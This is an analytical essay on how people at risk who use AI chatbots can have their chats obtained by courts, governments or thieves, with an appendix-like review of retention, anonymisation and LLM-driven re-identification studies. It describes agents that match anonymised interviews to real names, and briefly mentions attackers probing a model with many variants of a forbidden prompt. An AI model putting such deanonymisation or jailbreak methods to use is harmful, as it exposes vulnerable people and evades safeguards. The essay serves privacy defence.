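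The civil subpoena rules that OpenAI (2026) published in April push litigants in the same direction. OpenAI accepts subpoenas from two California courts, and from elsewhere once a California court has taken them up. It promises to notify the user before disclosing anything, if the law allows and it considers this appropriate. It may object if the litigant has not first tried to get the data from their opponent. It also warns that it may be unable to find an account from just a name or phone number. These obstacles help a survivor whose husband knows her number but not the email address she signed up with.

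A user may be able to withhold chats that are legally privileged. Attorney–client privilege covers confidential conversations with a lawyer, and the work-product doctrine covers material prepared for a lawsuit. Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (2026) describes two federal rulings from February 2026 that reached opposite results on AI chats. In New York, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled against Bradley Heppner, a businessman charged with fraud, who had used Claude to prepare reports on his defence. In Michigan, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti protected the ChatGPT conversations of a woman representing herself in a civil case.

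According to O'Melveny's summary, Rakoff found that the attorney–client privilege did not apply because Heppner's chats with Claude were not confidential. He found that the chats were not work product either, because Heppner's lawyer had not told him to use Claude. The chats were among the documents and devices seized at Heppner's home, according to Akin's *Court Finds AI Platform Communications Not Protected by Privilege* (2026), so the FBI did not need Anthropic's help to get them.

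That June, a New York state judge blocked a lending company's subpoena to OpenAI for a user's prompts and uploaded files. The user, John Recchio, was the company's former president and was representing himself against it. Justice Rhonda Fischer ruled that the chats were work product, and distinguished Rakoff's ruling because it came in a criminal case (The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026)). The company said it would appeal.

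Criminal defendants have had less success in protecting their chat records. Richard Kim, who was accused of defrauding investors in his company, asked a Manhattan judge that month to cancel a warrant to OpenAI, arguing that it would expose his discussions with his lawyers. *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege* (Lee, 2026) reported that the judge told OpenAI to withhold the records while she considered his request. She then let the warrant stand, but allowed Kim to claim privilege over particular items later. Kim could make his argument only because he learned of the warrant before OpenAI had answered it.

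The civil rulings may help asylum seekers in the United States, where the government does not have to provide a lawyer in deportation cases and many people represent themselves. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft her asylum statement is doing much the same thing as Recchio did. But immigration courts have their own rules on evidence, and a judge might see a question about passports as a request for information unrelated to a lawsuit. If prosecutors wanted to find the driver who took Mariam over the river, her chats would have little protection under Rakoff's reasoning.

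The Washington Post found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years. In one, a teenager had sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over social media addiction. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a message asking what his father meant by saying he would get a million-dollar settlement. The true number must be higher, because most evidence never reaches a public file. ABC17 News describes a Virginia murder trial in which a conversation with Snapchat's AI was key evidence. Investigators also used a ChatGPT conversation in the Los Angeles wildfire arson case.

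There is less evidence from family disputes. Pink Tape, a British family law blog, reports that a court admitted ChatGPT prompts in family proceedings in much the same way as internet search history. According to the blog, such prompts will probably matter most when a child has an unexplained injury, since a carer's questions could reveal what they knew about it. *Your Divorce Attorney Wants You to Stop Using ChatGPT*, from the American law firm Ward and Smith, warns that the other spouse could obtain chats about a divorce, and NNEDV fears their "weaponization in court". Neither organisation describes a case in which an abuser used a survivor's chats against her, but family courts often sit in private, so such a case might leave no public trace.

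One of the Washington Post's cases did involve abuse, but the record helped the victim. A Florida man repeatedly told ChatGPT how he planned to harm his ex-girlfriend. The conversations corroborated the threats he had sent her anonymously, and he pleaded guilty.

Civil courts can also order disclosures far larger than those in the police figures. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give news organisations and authors 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case. The plaintiffs wanted to know whether ChatGPT had copied their work and had no interest in the users, who were not accused of anything. Few users could have objected before the judge decided.

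### When the government asking is the danger

Requiring a legal order protects an at-risk user only if the courts are independent. Even where they are, officials sometimes use minor legal powers to identify their critics. In 2017 US Customs and Border Protection used a summons meant for customs investigations to demand that Twitter identify who was behind an anonymous account that criticised immigration policy. Twitter sued, and the agency withdrew the summons the next day. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security sent Meta subpoenas seeking the identities of people whose accounts reported on immigration raids, and withdrew some of them after the account owners went to court.

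Those demands did not need a judge's approval, and none were for private messages. A government could send an AI company the same kind of demand for an account holder's name. OpenAI promises to notify users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids notice, which gives them a chance to object. But an undocumented migrant who receives such a notice may be too frightened to hire a lawyer and go to court.

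Foreign governments usually have more difficulty getting chat records. The standard route is mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to get an order from the second country's courts. This can take months, and the second government can refuse. OpenAI also answers some foreign orders directly, if a company in the issuing country would have to obey them and they comply with US law and international human rights principles. People in the European Economic Area and Switzerland get ChatGPT from OpenAI's Irish company, which generally requires an order under Irish law.

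New EU rules on electronic evidence, due to apply from August 2026, will let a judge in one member state order a company in another to hand over content within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. For most crimes, the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The authorities where the company is based usually receive a copy of the order and can object, for instance if it would clearly violate fundamental rights. Helping people to cross a border illegally carries more than three years in several member states, so a Greek judge investigating the driver of a migrant boat might use such an order to get a passenger's chats from a company in Germany. The rules may not cover AI chatbots, because a service that stores users' data falls under them only if storage is a defining part of the service.

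The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, would involve many more governments, including authoritarian ones, in cross-border requests for chat records. It takes effect once 40 states have ratified it. It covers electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if no computer was involved. If Mariam's home state charged her uncle with people smuggling, it could ask her host state for the agency's chat log. The host state may refuse if it has substantial grounds to believe that the real aim is to punish someone for their political opinions. But the request would describe a smuggling case and hardly mention her brother's newspaper, so an official with 50 other requests might approve it.

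None of these safeguards applies when the persecuting state controls the provider. Laws that Russia passed in 2016 require online messaging services to store users' messages for up to six months and to give the security services what they need to decrypt them. In 2017 the FSB used these powers to demand help decrypting six people's Telegram messages. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2024 that the rules violated the right to privacy, but Russia had already left the European human rights system.

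China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and gives companies no realistic way to challenge a demand in an independent court. The Chinese company DeepSeek says in its privacy policy that it stores its chatbot's data in China. A Uyghur exile in Istanbul who asks that chatbot for help with an asylum form may therefore be sending her answers to a company that has to assist the government she fled. The risk depends on where the conversation is sent rather than on where the model was made. DeepSeek publishes many of its models for anyone to download, and an agency could run one on its own servers without sending the company anything.

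### Who can refuse an order

UN agencies have the strongest legal protection. Under the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, documents that belong to the UN are "inviolable wherever located", and its property is immune from search no matter who holds it. UNHCR can therefore argue that messages on a contractor's server are protected. But it can only do so if it knows that the contractor has been ordered to hand them over, and a court can forbid the contractor to tell it. A sensible contract would require the contractor to claim the immunity itself and to pass any demand to UNHCR where the law allows.

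The ICRC is legally a private Swiss association, so it does not get this protection automatically. It has negotiated agreements with more than 100 states, and many of these agreements protect its files and excuse its staff from testifying. The International Criminal Court's rules also treat the ICRC's confidential information as privileged. National Red Cross and Red Crescent societies generally lack these immunities, even though they collect much of the information for the ICRC's family tracing service. A judge could therefore obtain a person's account from the national society even if the ICRC's copy is protected.

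Immunity protects records only from authorities that respect it. It didn't stop the Houthis from carrying servers out of UN buildings, and it doesn't prevent an agency from choosing to share data, as UNHCR did with the Rohingya register.

Most charities have no immunity. In February 2024 the attorney general of Texas demanded records from Annunciation House, a Catholic charity that shelters migrants in El Paso, including logs that identified the people it had helped. He gave it one day to comply. The charity went to court and won at first, but in May 2025 the Texas Supreme Court allowed the attorney general to continue his lawsuit to close the charity. Annunciation House had lawyers and worked in a country where it could publicly defy a senior official. A small charity in Mariam's host country could lose its registration for doing the same, and its director might go to prison.

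Chats may have a better claim to protection if a legal aid clinic runs the chatbot under its lawyers' supervision and asks clients to use it to prepare their cases. Rakoff rejected Heppner's claim partly because no lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude. No court has tested such an arrangement. The clinic would need a confidentiality agreement with the model provider, and it would have to decide when a stranger who messages it on WhatsApp becomes a client.

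## Does a short retention period protect people?

A charity that can't refuse a court order can still delete its chats quickly. It can keep each conversation only long enough to answer a follow-up question or check a mistake, then erase it. How much this protects users depends on how soon someone tries to obtain the record, and on whether every company that holds a copy erases it.

### What the providers keep

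The table gives the rules for ordinary users from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. The last two rows are mainly for organisations, such as an aid agency that builds a bot, and draw on separate pages like Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*

| Kind of chat | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
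|---|---|---|---|
| Saved | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Deleted by the user | Up to 30 more days; longer if already de-identified, or for security or legal reasons | Up to 30 more days; longer if flagged or if the law requires it | Removed, but chats that human reviewers have read stay for up to three years |
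| Temporary | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days on business plans, unless flagged | 72 hours |
| Used for training | No separate limit given | Up to five years, de-identified | Up to three years if a person reviewed it |
| Flagged as harmful | No fixed limit | Text for up to two years, risk scores for up to seven | No fixed limit |
| Business customers | 30 days for most uses of the API, the interface for developers | 30 days for the API | The customer's administrator decides; 72 hours if history is off |
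| Zero data retention | Approved customers only; flagged images stay | By agreement; 30 days by default on the newest models | None in the app |

At-risk users are more likely than most to have a chat flagged, and Anthropic may keep the text of a flagged chat for two years instead of 30 days. Google's reviewers read only a subset of chats, and Google disconnects those chats from the user's account before outside contractors see them. But a user who deletes everything can't take back a chat that a reviewer has already read.

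If someone uploads a photo of her asylum letter to ChatGPT for translation and then deletes the conversation, the photo may still remain in a separate library. If she used a customised version of ChatGPT that sends data to another company, that company may keep the data for more than 30 days, even if the chat was temporary (OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*).

Companies also change their retention periods. Anthropic extended its period to five years for users who let it train on their chats (*Updates to our consumer terms*, 2025). The change covers new chats and old ones that the user resumes, so adding one question to an old chat can extend how long it is kept.

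Zero data retention would suit Mariam's agency best, but it is becoming harder to get with the most capable models. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep prompts and replies from those models for 30 days. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says this is because some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work.

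Banks, hospitals and law firms objected, and Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. Less than three months later, Anthropic eased its data retention requirement (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can now get zero retention on several of these models for a limited time, but only for their "own internal business applications". A public chatbot for asylum seekers doesn't seem to qualify, so the agency would probably have to use an older model.

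Both companies are also building systems that monitor for misuse without letting their own staff read the chats. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which the customer stores the content on servers it controls. Software checks related conversations for patterns, and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of any alert. This is a good arrangement for a bank, but for a small charity it could be worse than letting OpenAI keep the chats for 30 days, because OpenAI's "zero retention" would require the charity to keep a log that the local police can demand.

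### How much a thief can take

Suppose a helpline has 2,000 conversations a day and a thief copies its whole database. If the helpline deletes conversations after 7 days, the thief gets 14,000 of them. If it deletes them after 30 days, he gets 60,000, and if it keeps them for three years, he gets 2,190,000.

The retention period also determines how long each person is at risk. If one such theft happens at a random moment in the five years after a woman writes, the chance that her conversation is still stored is about 0.4% under the 7-day rule, 1.6% under the 30-day rule and 60% under the three-year rule.

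These figures hold only if the helpline deletes every copy on time. If it deletes conversations from the live database after seven days but keeps backups for another 30, a thief who reaches the backups gets 74,000 conversations.

An intruder who stays in a system can also copy new records as they arrive. The ICRC confirmed its breach 70 days after the hackers entered, and in that time this helpline would receive 140,000 new conversations.

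| Retention period | Copied in one night | Copied over 70 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 14,000 | 154,000 |
| 30 days | 60,000 | 200,000 |
| Three years | 2,190,000 | 2,330,000 |

Cutting retention from three years to 30 days prevents more than nine-tenths of the loss, whether the intruder steals the records in one night or stays for 70 days. Cutting it again to seven days prevents 77% of the remaining loss in the one-night theft but only 23% in the 70-day one. Once retention is down to 30 days, the helpline would do better to spend its money on detection. If it kept the 30-day rule but caught the intruder within a week, he would get 74,000 conversations, less than half of what he could take in 70 days under the seven-day rule.

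### The New York Times and the deleted chats

In May 2025 a US court stopped OpenAI from keeping its promise to delete chats within 30 days. The New York Times had sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles, and other news organisations brought similar cases. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it repeated their articles to users, so they saw each deleted chat as possible evidence lost.

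The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. In January 2025 she asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. She didn't get a clear answer, and on 13 May she issued an *Order* (2025) requiring OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

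OpenAI objected that it already had tens of billions of conversations and that nobody had shown the deleted ones were different. Three days later, in a second *Order* (2025), Wang repeated her January example of a user who finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and deletes his chats. If many people did this, the copying would look rarer in the remaining logs than it really was.

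That is a fair point about evidence, but it doesn't obviously justify keeping everyone's deleted chats. A random sample might have shown whether the deleted chats differed from the others. Wang invited both sides to suggest ways to limit the order, and the court later had OpenAI carry out a sampling exercise, but the results are blacked out in the public court papers.

The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and business customers using the API without zero data retention, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans or customers with zero data retention. A refugee on a free account therefore lost the ability to delete her chats, while a lawyer whose firm had an Enterprise plan could still delete his. If Mariam had written to an agency with an ordinary API account that June, OpenAI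 would have had to keep her message, and she would have had no way of knowing.

OpenAI published its explanation on 5 June, more than three weeks after the order. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* describes users' anger when they learned that the company had been keeping deleted and temporary chats. Anyone who deleted a dangerous conversation in those weeks believed it would soon be gone.

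OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, and Wang confirmed this in an order on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, along with data from accounts that the Times had flagged (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*). OpenAI says the remaining data is limited, dates from April to September 2025, and excludes conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The data presumably starts in April because chats that people had deleted in the 30 days before the original order were still on the servers.

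A small legal and security team can open this store only to meet legal obligations, which would seem to include complying with a police warrant. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was not giving the data to the Times or anyone else "at this time".

### The 20 million conversations

OpenAI had to hand over a random sample of consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order began, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Most of the people in the sample had probably not deleted their chats.

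OpenAI reports in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The news organisations later asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step, but OpenAI then refused to provide the full sample. OpenAI argued in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that, by the news organisations' account, only 0.001% to 0.006% of the chats might be relevant. That is 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million conversations.

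The Times and its allies replied that privacy was "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2025). They also had a statistical reason to want the irrelevant chats, since calculating how often ChatGPT repeats articles requires the chats in which it doesn't. Wang ruled for them, partly because of the removal of identifying details and other privacy safeguards. In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein found that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the value of the evidence (MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026)).

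By then OpenAI had delivered the sample once, in December 2025, with more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. Wang called it unusable, and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions the next month. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she ordered OpenAI in March to produce 88 million more logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. Other companies face similar demands. OpenAI notes that Anthropic was willing to produce five million of its users' conversations in a separate case.

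In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order and had to replace more than a million conversations, about 5% of those chosen for the sample, because they no longer existed. If this is true, OpenAI disobeyed the court, but it also deleted those users' chats as it had promised them.

The News Plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI already had a set of 78 million de-identified conversations while it was telling the court that it could not easily search its logs. If so, that figure gives some idea of how many chats could fall under the exception in OpenAI's retention rules for already de-identified conversations. A user who deleted her original chat could not have removed her words from such a set.

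OpenAI replied in August that the news organisations were trying to "rewrite history" and that it had spent millions of dollars providing evidence (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). In early November the two sides were still waiting for a ruling on the main question, whether OpenAI's use of the articles was lawful (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

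The order requiring OpenAI to keep deleted chats lasted about four and a half months and affected people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. For an agency choosing between a 30-day rule and zero retention at the model provider, this exemption is the best reason to choose zero. A local court could still issue a similar order for the agency's own log.

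### How AI chats have leaked

In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. The oldest entries were about three weeks old, so deleting logs after 30 days would not have removed any. Deleting them after 7 days would have removed perhaps two-thirds of the entries, if traffic was steady.

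Chat & Ask AI, a phone app that passes users' questions to models from several large companies, leaked much more. In early 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that a misconfigured database had exposed about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. A researcher who accessed it could read people's whole chat histories, including questions about suicide. The model companies' deletion rules did not protect these messages, because the app kept its own copy, as the vendor of Mariam's bot does. A short deletion deadline at the app would have helped a great deal.

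Some chats became public because users shared them. In July 2025 the magazine Fast Company found about 4,500 ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. People had created a link to send to somebody and ticked a box that let search engines find it, though some probably didn't understand what the box did. OpenAI removed the option within days. The next month Forbes counted more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok, whose share button had exposed them to search engines without warning users. Deleting a shared chat after 30 days would help only if the link also stopped working and nobody had saved the page.

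Browser extensions can copy a chat before any retention period starts. In December 2025 the security firm Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free Chrome extension with about six million users, had been collecting users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots since July. Related extensions from the same publisher brought the total to more than eight million users. Urban VPN Proxy offered to hide people's internet traffic, a feature a dissident might look for. It sent the chats to its publisher's servers, so neither temporary mode nor zero retention at the AI company would have protected its users.

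These sizes can't be compared because some count log lines and others count messages, conversations or users. They also come from researchers and journalists who looked for problems and reported them, which a spy who found the same open database would not have done.

### What a deadline stops

Short retention works best against people who seek the records long after the chat. A husband who sues for custody a year after his wife wrote to a helpline will find nothing, and neither will a new government or a foreign state that has to go through another country's courts. Police in the operator's own country can prevent deletion with a preservation request, but they have to know whom they are looking for before the chat is deleted. Even a one-year limit would have protected many of the people who wrote to the Belaruski Hajun bot in 2022.

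A short retention period does little against someone who is already monitoring the user when she writes, such as an intruder in the vendor's system, a mobile carrier that records when she connects, or a husband who reads her phone the same evening. It also doesn't delete copies the operator has already shared, such as chats an agency sends to a government ministry every Friday.

Companies already have much of the data needed to judge the value of short retention. For each government request, OpenAI could record the age of the oldest chat it disclosed, then publish how many were under a week old, under a month, under a year and older. It could also count the requests for which it had nothing to disclose because the chat had been deleted. Deleting chats by default after 30 days would have blocked most of the disclosures if most of the disclosed chats were older than that, but very few if most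 were only a few days old.

Breach reports could also show whether a short retention period protects people when records are stolen. They usually give the number of records, but they would be more useful if they also gave how old the records were and how many days the intruder had access. With those figures from even 50 breaches of chat services, an agency could work out whether to spend its next month's budget on faster deletion or better detection.

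## Does removing names protect people?

An operator that wants to keep chats past a short deadline can remove the names first. The judge in the New York Times case relied partly on this step when she ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations. Removing names helps, because someone who steals a log without phone numbers can't simply look Mariam up. But the rest of her message may still identify her, especially to someone who already knows a little about her.

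### What people leave in their chats

Two 2026 studies used the ChatGPT histories of the same 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) had a language model check 179,057 conversations for health information after ordinary redaction software had replaced names, places and phone numbers. The model found health information in 21.31% of them and rated 3.62% as a high or extreme risk, typically because the user had named a clinic, given a patient number or written about a stigmatised subject such as HIV or drug use.

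Two people checked 200 of the model's ratings and agreed with 94% of them. However, the model was instructed to assume that any symptom, drug or test result a person mentioned was their own unless they said otherwise, so the 21% probably includes some questions about relatives.

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, found personal information of some kind in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. Most of it concerned ordinary matters such as work, study and habits. About 6,400 messages, or 1.5% of those with personal information, touched on political views.

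The donors came from Clickworker, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They had to export and upload their entire ChatGPT history, which takes some technical skill. The researchers dropped anyone who had sent ten messages or fewer. The sample also leaves out people who would never give a stranger their chats, probably including most dissidents and women hiding from a husband. These people may have more to reveal than the donors, or they may be more careful about what they type.

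Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, asked how much a reader could learn about someone from one conversation. They simulated the conversations using 240 profiles from a US national health survey, a third each from people with low, moderate and serious distress. One AI model played each person, with instructions to treat personal details as private, and another played the chatbot. A model then read each transcript and tried to guess 21 traits, such as age, occupation and history of counselling.

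On average, it recovered 33% of a profile with its first guesses and 41% with three guesses per trait. With three guesses, it got at least one of six sensitive mental health traits right in 239 of the 240 conversations, and all six right in 45% of conversations.

Those last two figures are probably too high for real users. One of the six traits, the level of distress, had only three possible values, so three guesses would almost always include the right one. The invented patients also talked about how depressed they were three times as often as people in real counselling transcripts, and revealed their age only about half as often. Real conversations may therefore expose less about illness and more of the basic facts, such as age, that help to find someone. The model could recover a lot about a person without identifying them, and it worked out the region of the country in only one of the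 conversations.

### The notes a chatbot keeps

ChatGPT's memory feature saves short notes about users and draws on them in later chats. Zaman and Hoque found 7,051 notes belonging to 766 of the donors, or about nine each. ChatGPT had saved 95.36% of these notes without an explicit request from the user.

Zaman and Hoque also report that 41% of the notes contained health information, but this seems inconsistent with their own risk scores. The model gave 82% of the notes its lowest score, which was meant only for text with no personal health information. Many of the notes in the 41% recorded an age or occupation, so the share with real medical content may be below a fifth.

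Even so, a note can turn a passing remark into a lasting label. If someone asks about a cough one evening, the note may record a persistent symptom. A suspicious husband would also need hours to read the 427 messages that the median donor had sent, but he could read nine notes in a minute. An agency that removes names from its transcripts should also remove them from any saved notes, including those that the IRC's Alma keeps from earlier chats.

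The study covers an older version of the feature. By September 2026 OpenAI had made a general summary the default, and users had to switch back to the old version to see individual notes.

### Eight people in a camp

Suppose an agency removes the names from its chats with people in a refugee camp of 30,000. One woman's chat still gives a nationality shared by a third of the camp, a month of arrival shared by 1 in 24 people and an occupation shared by 1 in 50. The number of people who fit all three is about

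30,000 × 1/3 × 1/24 × 1/50 ≈ 8.

If she also mentions having twins, and 1 in 20 people in the camp have twins, the expected number of other people who match falls to about 0.4. The chance that she is the only match is about two in three.

This calculation assumes that the traits are independent, so that knowing someone's nationality doesn't help you predict when they arrived or what work they do. Refugees' traits are rarely independent. If an attack on one town drove most of that month's arrivals across the border, nine in ten of them might share her nationality, and the first three traits would leave about 22 people instead of 8. The calculation can also overestimate how many people match. If she is a midwife and almost all the other midwives come from a different country, three traits may be enough to single her out.

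To find her name, someone needs a second source that lists the same traits alongside names. A host government with the camp register could search it in seconds, while a stranger abroad might not be able to identify her. Her neighbours don't need a register, because they already know who arrived in March and delivers babies. Police who are willing to question seven wrong people only need to narrow the list to eight.

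Language models make this worse by guessing facts the writer never stated. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which donors described their age, gender, religion, ethnicity or family role, then asked a model to infer who they were from the remaining messages. It guessed the right country for 95% of the Indians, 81% of the Brazilians, 75% of the Nigerians and 53% of the Pakistanis. The Brazilians were easy to identify because they wrote in Portuguese.

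The model was much worse at recognising people who didn't fit its stereotypes. It identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, often because it treated technical questions as a sign that the writer was a man. It put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group. An officer who used such guesses to narrow down a list of people in the camp would cross off some of the real authors and leave other people on it.

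Researchers have paid little attention to this kind of inference. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with models memorising their training data or with protecting chats from direct leaks.

### Putting a name to the text

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing some identifying details. It had used an AI to conduct the interviews, so the transcripts read much like chats. For *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li chose the 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work and had a language model search the web for it. The model found the right publication for six of them, including some theses with a single author. It also gave a seventh match with equal confidence, which Li rejected after checking by hand. Each attempt took about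 four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested their system on 33 of the scientists' interviews and judged that it named nine people correctly and two wrongly. In both studies, nobody asked the scientists to confirm the matches, so "correct" means that the published details closely matched the interview.

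Lermen and colleagues also ran tests on people whose identities they already knew. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent to identify them. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave up on most of the rest.

In a separate test, the researchers matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 forum accounts. At a threshold where 99% of claimed matches were right, the system found the accounts of 45.1% of these people, while an older method that didn't use language models found 0.1%. A larger pool of accounts gave people only limited extra protection. At a looser threshold, where 90% of claimed matches were right, the system found 68% of people among 1,000 accounts and 55% among 89,000.

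The amount of text made a much bigger difference. In a test on Reddit film forums, the system linked 3.1% of people who had discussed a single film in both places it compared, but 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more. A refugee who asks one question is therefore safer than one who has used the same bot for two years.

The Reddit test split each person's posts from a single account in two, which probably made the halves easier to match than two separate accounts would be. The Hacker News users were also easier to find than most people, because they had chosen to publish their names beside their accounts. The main test in *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) had a similar bias, because it used 822 interviews generated from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The best models named 47–48% of them. Three models that anyone can download named 15–28% from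 what they had learned in training, without searching the web.

The models were often wrong, but the stronger ones were usually right when they marked an answer as high confidence. Across the six strongest set-ups, only 18–45% of all suggested names were correct, compared with 89–97% of those marked high confidence. A careful investigator would keep only the high-confidence answers. Acting on the others could do great harm, because a model that missed the right person usually named somebody else. When the right name had appeared in the search results and the model still chose wrongly, it named a specific innocent person 82% of the time.

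Wen and Li also examined all 1,250 real interviews and confirmed 43 matches, or 3.4%. That rate is probably a better guide to how often ordinary professionals can be identified, although it counts only matches the researchers could verify. Many refugees have left fewer traces on the web than scientists have, and a farmer from a small village may have left none. An exiled journalist would be much easier to find. The experiments also show little about what a state could find, because it can search police files and registers that a web search can't reach.

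There is much less evidence from real chatbot logs. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), one of the few studies to try identifying people from such logs, used 1,916 masked ChatGPT sessions from a group of at most 12 people. An AI agent combined clues about location, work, research and career moves, and correctly named one member of the group. This shows that clues can add up across a conversation, but one success in such a small group is not enough to estimate how often it would happen elsewhere.

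Someone who holds a user's earlier, named chats doesn't need the web to identify that user's anonymous ones. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI company could match anonymous conversations to people it already knew. They used two collections of real chats, one general and one from programmers. At a threshold that wrongly matched 10% of strangers, they linked at least one conversation to the right person for up to about 10% of the known general users and 50–75% of the programmers. The programmers' figure is based on only about 30 people. Older chats were less useful for matching than recent ones.

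Suppose a thief has an old log with names and a newer one without them. If 1,000 women from the old log appear in the new one along with 1,000 newcomers, the general rate would give him about 100 correct matches and at least 100 wrong ones. These matches would be a poor basis for a prosecution, but an extortionist could write to all 200 people.

### Stronger redaction and rewriting

Ordinary redaction software looks for names, places, dates and organisations. It would remove "Kassala" from a chat but leave "the only woman who repaired pumps at the hospital". Wen and Li tested such software on 143 of their interviews, chosen because at least one model had identified the speaker. The software cut the models' average success rate at identifying speakers from 75% to 62%, but at least one model could still name the speaker in 85.3% of the interviews.

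The researchers then trained a small model to spot revealing phrases like these. Deleting them cut the average success rate to 35% while changing less than 3% of the text. An agency could run a model of that size on its own computer, so it wouldn't have to send the chats to another company for cleaning.

Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked about as well, at 34%, but it would make a chat log misleading. If the software changed a person's nationality from Eritrean to Sudanese, a reviewer might mark a correct answer about asylum as wrong. Some of the models also detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

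Chat records can be rewritten instead of deleted. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, built AURA, a tool that looks for the details most likely to identify a speaker, drafts several vaguer replacements and picks the safest. They tested it on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews. An AI had already linked each one to a person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. Three models then tried to identify the speakers again.

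To measure usefulness, the researchers listed 4,758 pairs of facts, each linking a speaker's background to something they had said. They then checked how much of this a reader could still recover.

| Treatment | Interviews identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary redaction software | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One request to a model, with short instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| One request to a model, with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
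| An earlier rewriting tool | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, main version | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Differential privacy, strictest setting | 0 | 0.0% |
| Differential privacy, loosest setting | 4–10 | 59.3% |

AURA protects people much better than redaction does, but it loses about a fifth of the information. Whether an agency can accept that depends on what is lost. In Mariam's message, AURA might turn the brother at the banned newspaper into "a relative's work", and a reviewer could still see that the bot had given her the wrong answer about passports. But if it also turned "my husband has my passport" into "I have no passport", the agency wouldn't learn that some users need advice about violent husbands who keep their documents.

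Pham and colleagues found that rewriting made almost no difference, which seems to contradict these results. The most likely explanation is that the attackers had different information. Li and colleagues tested attackers who searched the public web, so vaguer details gave them less to search for. Pham and colleagues tested an attacker who compared new chats with the same person's old ones. The rewriting tools hid names and writing style but not the subject of the conversation, and the attacker needed to link only one conversation per person. Rewriting may therefore protect a refugee from a stranger who downloads a published file, but not from the vendor that has her earlier chats or a thief who has stolen them.

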